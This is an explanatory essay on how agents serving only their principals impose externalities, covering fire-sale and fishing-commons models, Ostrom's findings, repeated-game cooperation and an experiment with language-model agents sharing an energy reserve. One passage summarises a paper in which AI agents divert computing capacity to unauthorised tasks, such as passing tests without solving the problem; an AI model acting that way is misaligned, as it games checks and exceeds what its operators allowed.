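# Why agents that serve only their own principals can ignore the costs they impose on the wider system

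## The argument and the terms it uses

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than the decision-maker and that nobody pays for. Economists have studied externalities for more than a century, mostly in the conduct of firms and households, such as factories whose smoke dirties the neighbours' washing and fishing fleets that overfish shared waters. The same reasoning applies to anyone who acts on another's behalf, from a fund manager to an AI system with authority to trade. If such an agent considers only its client's interests, losses to everyone else play no part in its decisions. When many such agents share a market, a network or a natural resource, they can leave all their clients worse off than they needed to be.

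Suppose ten investment funds each hold $100 million of the same asset, and each has told an AI agent to protect its own portfolio. After bad news, getting rid of the risk is worth $3 million to each fund, but each fund that sells its whole holding pushes the price down by 1% of its starting level. A fund that sells alone receives $99 million and sheds the risk, which leaves it with the equivalent of $102 million, while the other nine funds' holdings fall to $99 million each. All ten agents make this calculation and sell, so the price falls by 10%. Each fund receives $90 million, or the equivalent of $93 million once the $3 million benefit is added, compared with the $100 million it would still have had if all ten had held.

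The numbers are illustrative, and the situation is hypothetical for now. In *Agents of change*, a speech for the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. Breeden also warned that this could change quickly, and that agents that respond similarly to the same triggers could amplify price swings in a stressed market.

### The terms

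Each fund is a principal, the person or organisation an agent acts for. The agent makes decisions for the principal. Here it is trading software, but it could equally be a human broker. The externality is the $1 million by which one fund's sale reduces the value of each of the other nine holdings. It is a systemic externality because it works through a market price, which many parties share. Another example is the delay that one more driver causes on a crowded road.

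Internalising an external cost means making the decision-maker count it, through a price, a rule, an agreement or the decision-maker's own objective. In this example, a charge of $9 million per sale would achieve this. Selling leaves a fund only $2 million better off than holding, so no agent would sell if it had to pay the charge.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. In this example, all ten funds selling is a Nash equilibrium, since a fund that held while the other nine sold would have $91 million instead of $93 million. It is the only one, because selling beats holding by $2 million however many of the others sell. Economists use as a benchmark the social planner, an imagined single decision-maker who maximises the total payoff of all parties. A planner in charge of all ten funds would have them all hold, because each sale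 brings one fund $3 million but costs each of the ten $1 million. With *k* sellers, the total is 1,000 − 7*k* million dollars, which is highest when *k* is zero.

The idea is older than the word. Marshall, in *Principles of Economics*, first published in 1890, divided the savings from large-scale production into internal economies, which depend on a firm's own resources and management, and external economies, which depend on the general development of its industry. Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare*, which followed in 1920, gave a broader account of how private and social interests come apart. An investor looks at the private net product, what the investment yields to the investor. The social net product also includes whatever the investment does for or to everyone else, and where the two differ, self-interest will not make national output as large as it could be. Factory smoke was one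 of Pigou's examples: it damages buildings and vegetables and makes people spend more on laundry and artificial light, and the factory pays for none of this. The word "externality" entered the economics literature only in 1957, in an article by Francis Bator, according to the history in Medema (2020), in *“Exceptional and Unimportant”?*

### Direct effects and effects through prices

Some effects on others are direct: smoke harms the laundry whatever happens to the price of laundering, and a fleet that takes too many fish leaves fewer in the sea. An effect that works only through a change in market prices is called a pecuniary externality. The economist Jacob Viner distinguished between the two kinds in the early 1930s. The distinction matters because a price change that hurts one side of a market helps the other.

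Pigou discussed towns that held back electric lighting to protect the earnings of their gas plants. The owners of older plants lose when a better method lowers the price of what they sell, but their customers gain at least as much. Pigou concluded that this loss is not part of the social cost of the new method, and that businesses *should* ignore it.

This is a problem for the example of the ten funds. When they all sell, they receive $100 million less than they would have at the earlier price, and the buyers pay $100 million less. A planner who also counts the buyers cannot treat that sum as waste. The ten principals are worse off than if all the funds had held, but the buyers are better off. The fall in price harms the wider system only if it does further damage, for instance by pushing funds past their debt limits and forcing them to sell.

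Recent writing on AI agents does not always distinguish the two kinds of effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers an AI agent that orders supplies. The order changes a rival's revenue and, if the product is critical to safety, the risk to workers. The text treats both effects as one externality on people who had no say in the delegation. On Pigou's reasoning, the rival's lost revenue is like the gas plant's, and only the risk to workers is like the smoke.

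### The argument in five steps

1. The agent's objective contains only its principal's payoff.
2. The agent's actions affect others through something they share.
3. No price, rule, agreement or expected retaliation brings those effects back to the agent or its principal.
4. So the agent chooses as if the effects on others were zero.
5. When many agents do so, the total outcome is worse than one they could jointly reach.

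Step 4 follows almost by definition. If nothing in the objective refers to other people's losses, and nothing turns those losses into losses for the principal, they cannot change which option the agent ranks highest. The agent may know about them in full detail but gives them no weight.

Step 5 also requires the harm to be large enough compared with the gain. Suppose a sale is worth *g* to the fund that makes it and costs each of *n* funds an amount *d*. The agent sells whenever *g* is greater than *d*, because *d* is the only part of the damage that its own principal bears. A planner for the whole group would sell only if *g* were greater than *n* × *d*. With ten funds and a cost of $1 million each, separate choices therefore leave the group worse off when *g* is between $1 million and $10 million, and this range widens as the number of funds grows. If escaping the risk were worth $12 million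 to each fund, all ten agents would still ignore one another's losses and sell, but each fund would end at $102 million, better off than if everyone had held.

The problem is harder to avoid when an agent chooses an amount, such as how much to fish or pump, and not just yes or no. If the principal's payoff changes smoothly with the amount, a small reduction from the principal's best amount loses the principal very little, because the loss grows with the square of the reduction. The benefit to others grows in proportion to the reduction, so for a small enough reduction they gain more than the principal loses. If all the agents are in the same position and all make that reduction, every principal gains. By the same reasoning, agents do too little of what benefits others. Pigou's example, taken from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, was the lighthouse. Private investors build too few lighthouses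 because nobody can conveniently collect a toll from the ships they guide.

A legal remedy does not by itself refute premise 3, the claim that nothing brings the effects back to whoever caused them. Someone must first trace the harm to an actor, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out. A single bad order may be the combined result of a misleading web page, the software that retrieved it, the model that acted on it and the firm that let the model spend money.

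### How this differs from disobedience

The argument does not depend on malice, error or disloyalty. None of the ten agents aims to hurt the other funds. Selling is not a mistake, because even an agent that perfectly forecast the other nine sales would leave its client $2 million better off by selling than by holding. An agent that held for the sake of the other funds would cost its client $2 million, and the client would have good reason to replace it.

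The more familiar worry about delegation is the principal-agent problem. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) defines this as a situation in which a principal hands authority to an agent whose actions may not reflect the principal's best interests. Much writing on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, frames the problem this way.

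*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, combines both problems in one model. Firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which disobey by diverting some of it to an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the problem the test was for. The more the agents divert, the more likely a loss that hits the whole economy becomes. The people who invest in AI capacity are not disobedient, but they fit the five steps well: each is too small to affect the probability of the common loss, each takes it as given, and under the paper's conditions they together install too much capacity. (With two sectors instead of one, the market can install too little in one of them.) The externality in Pinter's model depends on the disobedience, since without diversion the agents would add nothing to the common risk, whereas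 the example of the ten funds involves no disobedient agents.

The two problems also need different solutions. Pigou noticed that a landlord and a tenant can fix a bad incentive between them by rewriting the lease, but that no contract between two parties will fix a harm to a third. Clearer instructions, closer monitoring and better training may all help an AI agent do what its principal wants, but they leave the other funds' losses unchanged. Pinter credits the economists Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit with drawing this distinction between alignment with an operator and alignment with society in 2022.

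Writers on AI safety now make this point often. *Collective Action Problems*, a textbook section, warns that reliable individual systems are not enough, because agents acting rationally in their own interest can produce outcomes that none of them wants. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, describes agents from different organisations that together cause harm while each pursues its principal's goals, and compares this to the overuse of common land. The experimental support is weaker than some of these statements suggest. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that aligned agents can form misaligned groups, but concedes that none of the studies it cites established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The bad group results in those studies might therefore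 come from flaws in individual agents.

### The reason to expect the opposite

Economics also has a well-known result on the other side, the first welfare theorem. It holds that in a competitive economy with complete markets and no externalities, every equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other feasible arrangement would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. "Competitive" means that nobody is large enough to move prices alone. "Complete" means that everything people care about has a market, including protection against each possible future event. The outcome may not be fair or have the highest total payoff, but it cannot involve the kind of waste in step 5, where everyone could have done better together.

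To prove this, suppose some other arrangement made one person better off and nobody worse off. The person who gains must be getting a basket of goods they could not afford at market prices, or they would have bought it already. Everyone else's new basket must cost at least as much as their old one, since otherwise they could have bought it and spent the change on something they liked even better. Together, the new baskets are therefore worth more at market prices than the old ones. But firms were already producing the most valuable output they could at those prices, so the economy cannot supply the new baskets.

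The first step of the proof fails when there is an externality. A household might gladly give up part of its basket for cleaner air, but no shop sells any, so we can't infer from its purchases whether cleaner air was worth the cost.

Delegation to AI does not by itself undermine the theorem. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) observes that it separates the one who chooses from the one whose welfare counts, and *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) lists ways an agent's choices can depart from its principal's interests, such as when the agent is biased towards certain marketplaces or manipulated by a third party. In these cases, the agent fails to serve its principal faithfully. If an agent chooses exactly as its principal would, the theorem is as sound as it was before, and the five steps assume such an agent. So the dispute is over how often the theorem's conditions fail in the places where agents act.

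Economists have long disagreed about how common such costs are. Pigou thought private and social interests diverged everywhere. According to Medema, Tibor Scitovsky wrote in 1954 that direct effects between producers were so rare that the standard examples were "somewhat bucolic" ones about bees and orchards, and that regulation usually took care of nuisances such as smoke. Interest in externalities as a practical problem revived only when economists turned to the environment and to cities. Frank Knight had made a different objection in 1924. He argued that a road gets too crowded because nobody owns it, and that an owner who charged for its use would bring traffic to the efficient level without a tax. Knight's point concerns premise 3, and it is a good one wherever somebody can own the shared thing and collect the charge.

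In the case of the ten funds, whether the $100 million is a cost to the wider system or only a transfer depends on whether markets are complete. If each fund could have insured in advance against a fall in the price, on terms that reflected the risk, the $100 million would have passed between parties who had agreed to bear it. Real markets offer only some of that insurance. In 1986 Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz proved that when markets are incomplete or information is imperfect, competitive outcomes are in general inefficient, and that a government with no better information than the traders could still improve on them. Under those conditions an effect that works only through prices can do real damage, as when a fall in price forces a fund that has borrowed against its holding to sell.

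## Overuse of a shared resource: the basic model

People who share a pasture or a fishing ground each decide how much to take, and when they decide separately they tend to take more than is good for the group. Economists and political scientists study this mostly in common-pool resources, such as fisheries, forests and groundwater. It is hard to keep people out of these resources, and what one user takes leaves less for the others.

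### From Lloyd to Hardin

William Forster Lloyd, an Oxford economist, described the problem in *Two lectures on the checks to population*, which he gave in 1832 and published the following year. "Why are the cattle on a common so puny and stunted?" he asked, as quoted in Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*. He answered that a farmer who adds cattle to his own fully stocked field gains nothing, because the new animals eat what his others would have eaten, whereas on a common they take most of their food from other people's cattle. Lloyd wrote that both kinds of pasture have a "point of saturation" beyond which no prudent owner adds stock, but that this point is different on a common.

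Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, examined the economics of overuse, whereas Lloyd had examined the state of the grass and the cattle. He argued that what people call depletion or overexploitation in fisheries happens because the sea yields no economic rent, meaning income beyond what it costs to catch the fish. The first boats on a good fishing ground earn more than their costs. This attracts more boats, which nobody has the right to turn away, and they keep coming until the average boat only just breaks even. "This is why fishermen are not wealthy," Gordon wrote, as quoted by Karpoff (2021) in *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'*. In 1955 the economist Anthony Scott compared this with a fishery that has a single owner, who would stop adding boats much sooner, once another boat added less to the value of the total catch than it cost to run.

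Mancur Olson extended the reasoning to groups of every kind, including trade unions and lobbies, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A member who works for a common goal bears the full cost of the work and gets only a share of the benefit. In a large group that share is tiny, so self-interested members contribute nothing, even if all of them would gain from the group's success. Olson argued that a small group can still succeed if one member's share of the benefit is worth the whole cost. A large group can succeed if it has what he called selective incentives, rewards or penalties that depend on whether each member contributed.

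The biologist Hardin (1968) gave the problem its name in *Tragedy of the Commons*, which asked readers to picture a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal receives nearly all the proceeds, which Hardin counted as +1, but bears only a fraction of the −1 of damage from overgrazing. Every herdsman therefore keeps adding animals, and the pasture is ruined. Hardin's main subject was human population growth, and he wanted society to limit the freedom to have children. He also applied the argument to pollution, where people put something into the commons instead of taking something out. He thought appeals to conscience were useless because people who respond to them lose out to people who ignore them. His remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", with taxes and parking meters as everyday examples. Economists had already made much of this argument. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues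 (1990) note that Gordon and Scott usually get the credit for the standard theory, and that Hardin mentions neither.

Hardin's arithmetic is also cruder than Lloyd's reasoning. Hardin concluded that each herdsman will enlarge his herd "without limit", which would follow only if another animal were worth as much on a crowded pasture as on an empty one. But each animal leaves less grass for the next, so at some point even the owner gains nothing by adding another. Lloyd's point of saturation accounts for this, as does the model below.

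### The model

Suppose *N* users share a fishing ground. User *i* fishes for *x*ᵢ days in a season, and *X* is the total for all users. Each day of fishing earns *A* − *bX* after costs, where *A* is what a day would earn if the ground were unfished, and *b* is how much each day of fishing lowers the earnings of every day, because it leaves fewer fish. User *i* therefore earns *x*ᵢ(*A* − *bX*).

A social planner would choose *X* to maximise the users' total surplus, *X*(*A* − *bX*) = *AX* − *bX*². Another day adds *A* − 2*bX* to this total, so the planner stops when this increase reaches zero, at *X* = *A*/(2*b*). The users together then earn *A*²/(4*b*).

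A user who cares only about their own earnings takes everyone else's days as given. Another day adds (*A* − *bX*) − *bx*ᵢ to the user's earnings, where *A* − *bX* is what the day itself earns and *bx*ᵢ is how much it reduces the earnings of the user's other days. The user stops adding days when the two are equal, so *bx*ᵢ = *A* − *bX*. The right-hand side is the same for everybody, so all users fish for the same number of days and *X* = *Nx*ᵢ. Substituting this gives *x*ᵢ = *A*/(*b*(*N* + 1)) for each user and *X* = *NA*/(*b*(*N* + 1)) in total. This is the only Nash equilibrium.

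Each day now earns *A*/(*N* + 1), and the total surplus is *NA*²/(*b*(*N* + 1)²). The planner's surplus is *A*²/(4*b*), so the users keep 4*N*/(*N* + 1)² of the possible surplus. This share depends only on the number of users.

| Users | Share of the harm each user counts | Total use compared with the planner's | Surplus kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 times | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 1.33 times | 89% |
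| 10 | 10% | 1.82 times | 33% |
| 100 | 1% | 1.98 times | 4% |

Two users are enough to lose part of the surplus, as Karpoff argues against Hardin's emphasis on population pressure. With more users, total use approaches twice the planner's level but never reaches it, while the surplus shrinks towards zero. In the limit, the average boat breaks even, as in Gordon's fishery. The model covers a single season, and nothing in it makes the fish die out. The loss is the fuel, boats and labour spent on catching fish that fewer boats could have caught more cheaply.

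With ten users, *A* at $110 and *b* at $1, a planner would have them fish for 55 days altogether, or 5.5 days each. Each day would earn $55, and each user would end the season with $302.50. If the users decide separately, each fishes for 10 days, for a total of 100. Each day then earns $10, and each user ends the season with $100.

At that point, a little more fishing earns $10 per extra day and reduces the earnings of the 100 days already being fished by $100 per extra day. The user who does the extra fishing owns ten of those 100 days and so loses $10, which exactly cancels the gain, so the user stops there. The other nine users lose the remaining $90, but this doesn't affect the decision. In general, an extra day does harm of *bX*, and each user counts only *bx*ᵢ, which is 1/*N* of it. A tax equal to the uncounted part could correct this.

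The algebra alone does not prove that anything is wasted. Antoine Augustin Cournot used the same mathematics in 1838 for firms that sell an identical product, where *x*ᵢ is a firm's output and *b* is the amount by which each extra unit lowers the market price. As the number of firms grows, their joint profit shrinks by exactly the percentages in the table, but their customers pay less and gain more than the firms lose. This effect is a pecuniary externality, like the losses of Pigou's gas plants. On the fishing ground, *b* stands for fish that are no longer there, and nobody gains from their absence. Anyone applying the model to a new case therefore first has to find out which kind of effect *b* represents.

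### How it differs from other games

Writers often describe overuse as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game each player does best by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if they all cooperated. The ten funds were in this position, since each always did better by selling than by holding.

The number of days each user should spend on the fishing ground depends on how much the others fish. When the other nine users fish for a total of 90 days, the tenth does best with 10 days. If the nine limited themselves to 49.5 days, the tenth would do best with 30.25, and if they fished for 110 days or more, the tenth would do best not to fish. If each user can choose only 5.5 or 10 days, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Each user earns more by choosing 10 days, whatever the others choose, even though everyone would be better off if all chose 5.5 than if all chose 10.

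One user's restraint achieves very little because the others respond by fishing more. Suppose one of the ten cuts back from 10 days to 5.5 for the common good. If nobody else reacted, this would cost that user about $20 and bring the other nine $405 in total. But each day of fishing now earns more, so the other nine increase their fishing to 10.45 days each. Total fishing falls only from 100 days to 99.55, and the income of the user who cut back drops from $100 to $57. Two US government biologists saw this in Alaska's fisheries in 1919. In a report that Karpoff quotes, they wrote that competitors would gladly take any fish that one canning firm spared for spawning.

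An agreement among all ten would raise each user's income to $302.50, but it would not be an equilibrium. A user who broke it while the other nine kept to it could fish for 30.25 days and earn $915, and the others would earn $166 each.

Coordination games lack this difficulty, because in them a good outcome is also an equilibrium. For example, two fishers can earn $300 each by hauling a large net together, or $100 each by fishing alone with rods. A fisher who turns up for the net without a partner earns nothing. If each expects the other to come, both come, and neither would earn more by switching to a rod. They can also get stuck with their rods, because neither gains by going to the net alone, but a phone call should be enough for them to agree to use the net.

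A phone call would not be enough for purely self-interested users of the shared fishing ground, because each would gain by breaking the promise they had just made. They need something that changes the payoffs, such as a fine. If the fine for going over 5.5 days were more than $613, each user would do best to keep the agreement as long as the others did. Repeated dealings can have a similar effect when users know that others will respond next season.

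### Communities that avoid the loss

In 2009 the political scientist Elinor Ostrom shared the Nobel prize in economics for her work on how people govern shared resources. Much of her evidence came from communities that had found ways not to overuse them. Starting in the 1980s, she and her colleagues at Indiana University screened more than 500 case studies by anthropologists, historians, engineers and others. Most left out basic facts such as the rules in use, but the team could compare 47 irrigation systems and 44 groups of inshore fishers. Thirty-three of the fishing groups had informal rules about who could fish in a place and how. Farmers ran 25 of the irrigation systems themselves, and 18 of those performed well. The team later built a database of 229 irrigation systems in Nepal, where farmer-run systems generally did better than government-run ones.

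Ostrom had hoped to find out which rules led to success, and gave up. The variety was too great: the team recorded 27 kinds of rule about who could use a resource and 112 about how, when or where they could use it, and what worked in one place failed in another. She looked instead for broader features that long-lasting systems had in common and failed ones lacked. She called these design principles, and in their later form there are eight:

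1. The resource has clear boundaries, and so does the group entitled to use it.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people bear costs in proportion to what they gain.
3. Most of the people affected can take part in changing the rules.
4. Monitors check both the users and the state of the resource, and they are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties start very low and rise for people who break the rules repeatedly.
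6. Users have quick and cheap ways to settle disputes.
7. The government recognises the users' right to make their own rules.
8. If the resource is part of a larger system, governance takes place in several nested layers.

Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás reviewed more than 100 studies that tested these principles, and about two-thirds supported them. This is good evidence that overuse is avoidable, but weaker evidence about what any one principle contributes, because nobody assigned the rules to communities at random. A community that already gets on well may find it easier both to monitor its members and to look after its forest. Ostrom herself warned against too much optimism, since many groups have tried to govern a resource and failed.

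Experiments avoid some of these difficulties. Ostrom and the economists Roy Gardner and James Walker gave each of eight people tokens to divide between an investment with a fixed return and a shared one whose return fell as the total invested in it grew. Their game has the same form as the fishing model, with *N* at 8 and *A*/*b* at 72, so the best total is 36 tokens and the equilibrium is 64. When people could not communicate, they invested even more than 64. When they could talk face to face between rounds, they earned far more, although nothing forced them to keep their promises and standard game theory implies that talk should make no difference. In another version they could not talk but could pay to fine one another, and they did this so much that the cost outweighed the benefits. Groups that talked and then chose to set up their own system of fines did best, earning 90% of the maximum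 possible return even after the fines were deducted.

Who makes the rule also seems to matter. In Colombia, Juan-Camilo Cardenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis ran a similar game with villagers who depended on real forests, this time about how long to spend gathering from a forest. In five villages, the players could talk to each other. In five others, the researchers announced a limit set at the ideal level, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round and a penalty for exceeding it. The villagers under the limit took more than those who had talked.

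The field cases contradict premise 3, that nothing brings the effects on others back to the person who causes them. Where neighbours watch the canal and fine a farmer who takes water out of turn, some of the harm comes back to the farmer. These cases do not refute the reasoning that follows from the premise. Ostrom and her co-authors found that the standard predictions held up fairly well where users did not know one another, could not communicate effectively and so could not develop agreements or sanctions.

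The experiments with talk also raise doubts about premise 1, at least for human beings. A promise without a penalty should not bind someone who cares only about their own payoff, unless they hope to influence later rounds. Many people evidently care about keeping their word or about the others in the group. Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt found signs of this outside the laboratory too, among fishers at a lake in north-eastern Brazil. Those who contributed more to a common fund in an experiment also used nets with wider mesh, which let young fish escape.

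### Open access and common ownership

Hardin's pasture had no owner and no limits on who could use it or how many animals they could bring. Economists call this open access. Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello (2019) argue in *Retrospectives* that Hardin confused it with a commons, in which a community shares a resource on terms it sets and can exclude outsiders. They also object to calling the pasture itself a commons, because the word describes a way of governing a resource, and the same pasture could be governed in other ways. Hardin later conceded that he should have written about the "unmanaged" commons.

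Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop (1975), in *"Common Property" as a Concept in Natural Resources Policy*, wrote that common property is not "everybody's property", because the word "property" means nothing unless it excludes somebody. European villages, for example, opened and closed the grazing season on the same dates for everyone, and villagers could graze only as many animals as they could feed at night and through the winter. Where that was not enough to prevent overgrazing, each user got a quota, such as one horse, two cows, ten hogs and six geese, a system the English called stinting. According to the paper, most of these commons in Britain ended because lords enclosed the land, not because of overgrazing. Wool had become profitable and farming methods were changing, and the lords often did not compensate the villagers. England and Wales still had 1.5 million acres of commons when the paper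 was written.

Karpoff attributes the whole problem to rights that do not exclude other users, and favours clearly assigned, tradable rights. In the model, however, a shared resource seems to need limits on both who may use it and how much each user takes. Ten villagers who closed their fishing ground to everyone else, but let each member fish as much as they liked, would still lose two-thirds of the surplus. Individual quotas would also fail if outsiders could still join. If ten newcomers joined the original ten and all twenty kept to 5.5 days each, they would fish for 110 days in total and earn nothing.

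## Resources that renew: patience, repeated dealings and short-sightedness

The fishing model covers a single season, but people who share a resource usually expect to use it again next year. If one of them overfishes now, the others may do the same in response, and there may be fewer fish left to catch. Some of the harm then falls on whoever caused it, so even a purely selfish user has a reason to hold back. Whether that reason is strong enough depends on how much users care about the future, how many of them there are, and what they can see of each other's behaviour.

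### Restraint backed by threats

Suppose the ten users from the fishing example return to the same ground every season and always find it fully restocked. They agree to fish for 5.5 days each, the planner's level, and that if anyone fishes more, they will all fish for 10 days in every season from then on. Game theorists call this a trigger strategy. The threat is believable because 10 days each is the Nash equilibrium of a single season, so nobody would gain by fishing a different number of days while the others fish 10.

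A user who breaks the agreement earns $915 that season instead of $302.50, a one-off gain of about $613. In every later season the user earns $100 instead of $302.50, a loss of $202.50. Whether the gain outweighs the losses depends on the user's discount factor, β, which is the value today of a dollar that arrives one season from now. β lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for more patient people. A dollar two seasons away is worth β², and so on, so losing $202.50 in every future season is equivalent to losing 202.50 × β/(1 − β) dollars today. This loss exceeds the $613 gain if β is above about 0.75.

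With *N* users, the agreement earns each of them *A*²/(4*bN*) a season. If the others keep to it, a cheat does best with *A*(*N* + 1)/(4*bN*) days, which earn *A*²(*N* + 1)²/(16*bN*²). After that, everybody gets the equilibrium payoff, *A*²/(*b*(*N* + 1)²). Subtracting shows that the one-off gain from cheating is (*N* + 1)²/(4*N*) times the loss in each later season, so the agreement holds if β/(1 − β) is at least that large. Solving for β gives

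β ≥ (*N* + 1)²/((*N* + 1)² + 4*N*).

This comes to 0.53 for two users, 0.75 for ten and 0.96 for a hundred. Equivalently, the agreement survives at any interest rate per season up to 4*N*/(*N* + 1)², which is also the share of the surplus that *N* users keep without an agreement. The algebra is the same for firms that tacitly restrict their output to keep prices up. *Application*, an MIT OpenCourseWare course chapter on cartels, covers that case in detail.

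Less patient users can still limit their fishing to some extent. At β = 0.5, the same threat can't hold ten users to 5.5 days, but it can hold them to about 7.8. Each then earns $251 a season, three-quarters of the way from $100 to $302.50. They could also use a harsher threat, of a type MIT OpenCourseWare calls carrot and stick. After a breach, everyone fishes for 15 days for one season, losing $40 a day, and then goes back to 5.5. Anyone who skips the punishment triggers it again. For ten users, this lowers the required β from 0.75 to 0.68, but for a hundred it makes almost no difference.

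These results depend on the same users returning each season, with no known final season. In a known final season, nobody fears retaliation, so everyone overfishes. The threat of retaliation then doesn't deter overfishing in the season before, since the others will overfish next season anyway, and by the same reasoning the agreement fails in every earlier season. An uncertain end does less damage, but it has the same effect as impatience. If users value next season's money at 0.95 of its value this season but face a one-in-four chance each year that the fishery will close permanently, their effective β is 0.71, which is too low for ten of them to sustain the best outcome with the trigger strategy.

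Users also have to notice breaches, but they don't need to know who cheated, because the punishment falls on everyone. *Cooperation in the Commons with Unobservable Actions* (Tarui, Mason and colleagues, 2006) models users who can see the stock of fish but not one another's catches. After a breach, everyone fishes at a loss for one period, and then the stock recovers and cooperation resumes. A bigger group has more people to share the work of punishing, and in a numerical example cooperation was easier with four users than with three. In still larger groups, each member's share of the benefits is so small that cooperation gets harder again. In real fisheries, if catches also vary with the weather, a poor season can look just like cheating, so the group must either let some cheating go unpunished or punish itself when nobody has cheated.

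James Friedman proved in 1971 that patient players can support cooperation by threatening to return to the one-season equilibrium, and Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin published a more general result in 1986. Such results, which economists call folk theorems, show what patient people could sustain, including many outcomes that nobody would want. Ten users patient enough to sustain 5.5 days each could also sustain seven, or go on fishing ten days each forever. They still have to settle on one arrangement, and the communities that Ostrom studied had meetings and rules for doing that.

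### The fish war

Overuse can also harm the user in later seasons, because the fewer fish survive this season, the fewer there are to breed. A model in which the ground restocks itself every spring leaves this out. Levhari and Mirman (1980) modelled it in *The Great Fish War*, at a time of frequent international disputes over fishing rights. Amir and Nannerup (2000), in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction*, derive that model's results for two users, and the same steps work for any number.

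If *y* is the stock that remains after everyone has fished, next season's stock is *y*ᵅ, where the growth exponent α is between 0 and 1. Stock is measured in units that make an unfished stock settle at 1. Each user's payoff in a season is the logarithm of their own catch, so an extra fish matters less to someone who has already caught many. Users affect one another only through the fish they leave. They don't interfere with each other's fishing, and their catches don't change the price of fish.

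Suppose every user takes a constant share of whatever stock there is. If the stock is 1% larger now, a user's catch is 1% larger this season, α% larger next season, α²% larger the season after, and so on. Discounted and added up, this is worth 1/(1 − αβ) times as much as a 1% rise in a single season's catch. A user who has to divide the available fish between a catch *c* now and a remainder *y* therefore maximises

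log *c* + (αβ/(1 − αβ)) log *y*,

and the best choice is to leave αβ/(1 − αβ) fish for every fish caught. A planner follows the same rule for the *total* catch, which means leaving a share αβ of the stock. But when each of *N* users applies it only to their own catch, the total catch is *N* times as large in relation to what remains. The share of the stock left is then

αβ/(αβ + *N*(1 − αβ)).

Take α = 0.5, for which the long-run stock happens to equal the share left each season.

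| | Share left, β = 0.95 | Share left as β approaches 1 | Long-run catch compared with the planner's, β = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 47.5% | 50% | 100% |
| 2 users | 31% | 33% | 86% |
| 10 users | 8% | 9% | 31% |

Ten users end up with less than a third of the catch a planner would get every season, and greater patience barely helps. Even if they cared about next season as much as this one, they would leave only 9% of the stock. Patience helped much more on the restocked fishing ground because users there could threaten each other. Levhari and Mirman assumed that users respond only to the current stock, regardless of who caused it to rise or fall. The others therefore don't reward a user who spares some fish, and they take most of the extra fish next season.

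Amir and Nannerup found that if every user had to fix their catches for all future seasons at the start, together they would take exactly what a planner would. Because the others' catches would be fixed, any fish a user spared, and its offspring, would still be there for that user to catch later. They suggest that regulators could require fleets to file long-term plans and fine those that depart from them. This would work only if the stock is predictable, and it would not help the users in the basic model, who lower one another's earnings within the same season.

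Threats can also work in the fish war, if users remember past catches. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, let them agree on smaller catches and return to the fish war after any breach. With α = 0.5, two users can sustain the planner's catch in this way if β is at least about 0.55, and ten can if it is at least about 0.62. (Cave also concluded that repeated or severe breaches limit how much cooperation is possible.)

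These thresholds look easy to meet largely because the logarithm makes living with a depleted stock very painful. Hannesson (1997), in *Fishing as a Supergame*, counted profits in money instead and found cooperation much harder to sustain. For a slow-growing stock that is cheap to fish, threats could keep at most two users cooperating at a β of 0.90, three at 0.95 and 15 at 0.99. On the restocked fishing ground, the same kind of threat would work for as many as 73 users at 0.95. The limit is lower where the stock carries over because a cheat can take in one season fish that the whole group has been leaving in the sea for years. If one user can fish somewhat more cheaply than the rest, the maximum soon falls to not much more than two. Hannesson thought a few neighbouring countries might manage to share a stock on these terms, but was much more pessimistic about the high seas, where the number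 of possible entrants was indefinite.

Users who look only at the stock can also take too little, as Dutta and Sundaram (1993) showed in *The Tragedy of the Commons?*. For example, everyone may fish lightly while the stock is above a threshold and plunder it once it falls below. The stock then serves as a record of past behaviour, but the threshold can as easily be too high as too low. Dutta and Sundaram also proved that when users look only at the stock, their equilibrium payoffs always fall short of the best possible. Sorger (1998), in *Markov Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games*, showed that a sufficiently productive resource has infinitely many of these equilibria. In some, the stock stays close to the efficient level for an arbitrarily long time before overuse begins. With enough users, though, fishing as hard as possible is also an equilibrium.

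Long-run self-interest can protect a shared resource, but the theory does not predict that it will. Experiments are needed to find out what AI agents do in this position.

### Four agents and an energy reserve

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, gave groups of AI agents a shared store of electricity that refills itself. Each group had four agents, all copies of one language model, and each agent managed the power supply of one simulated customer. Each customer generated power by day, with 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to spare and a battery to store it, and needed 10 kWh at night. That left each customer 2.75 kWh short in a normal round, or 11 kWh for the four together. An agent could switch off up to 3 kWh of its customer's night-time demand.

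They could cover the shortfall from the reserve, which held up to 60 kWh and started half full. Like a fish stock, it refilled fastest at half capacity and not at all when empty, and heavy use reduced its capacity. If the reserve could not cover the whole shortfall, the customers had to buy the rest from the grid at a high price.

The instructions told each agent to keep its own supply going for as long as the run lasted. They warned that drawing heavily would lower the reserve's capacity "for everyone, including you", but did not ask the agents to cooperate or to preserve the reserve. The agents could not communicate or see what the others had done, and they did not know that a run had 24 rounds.

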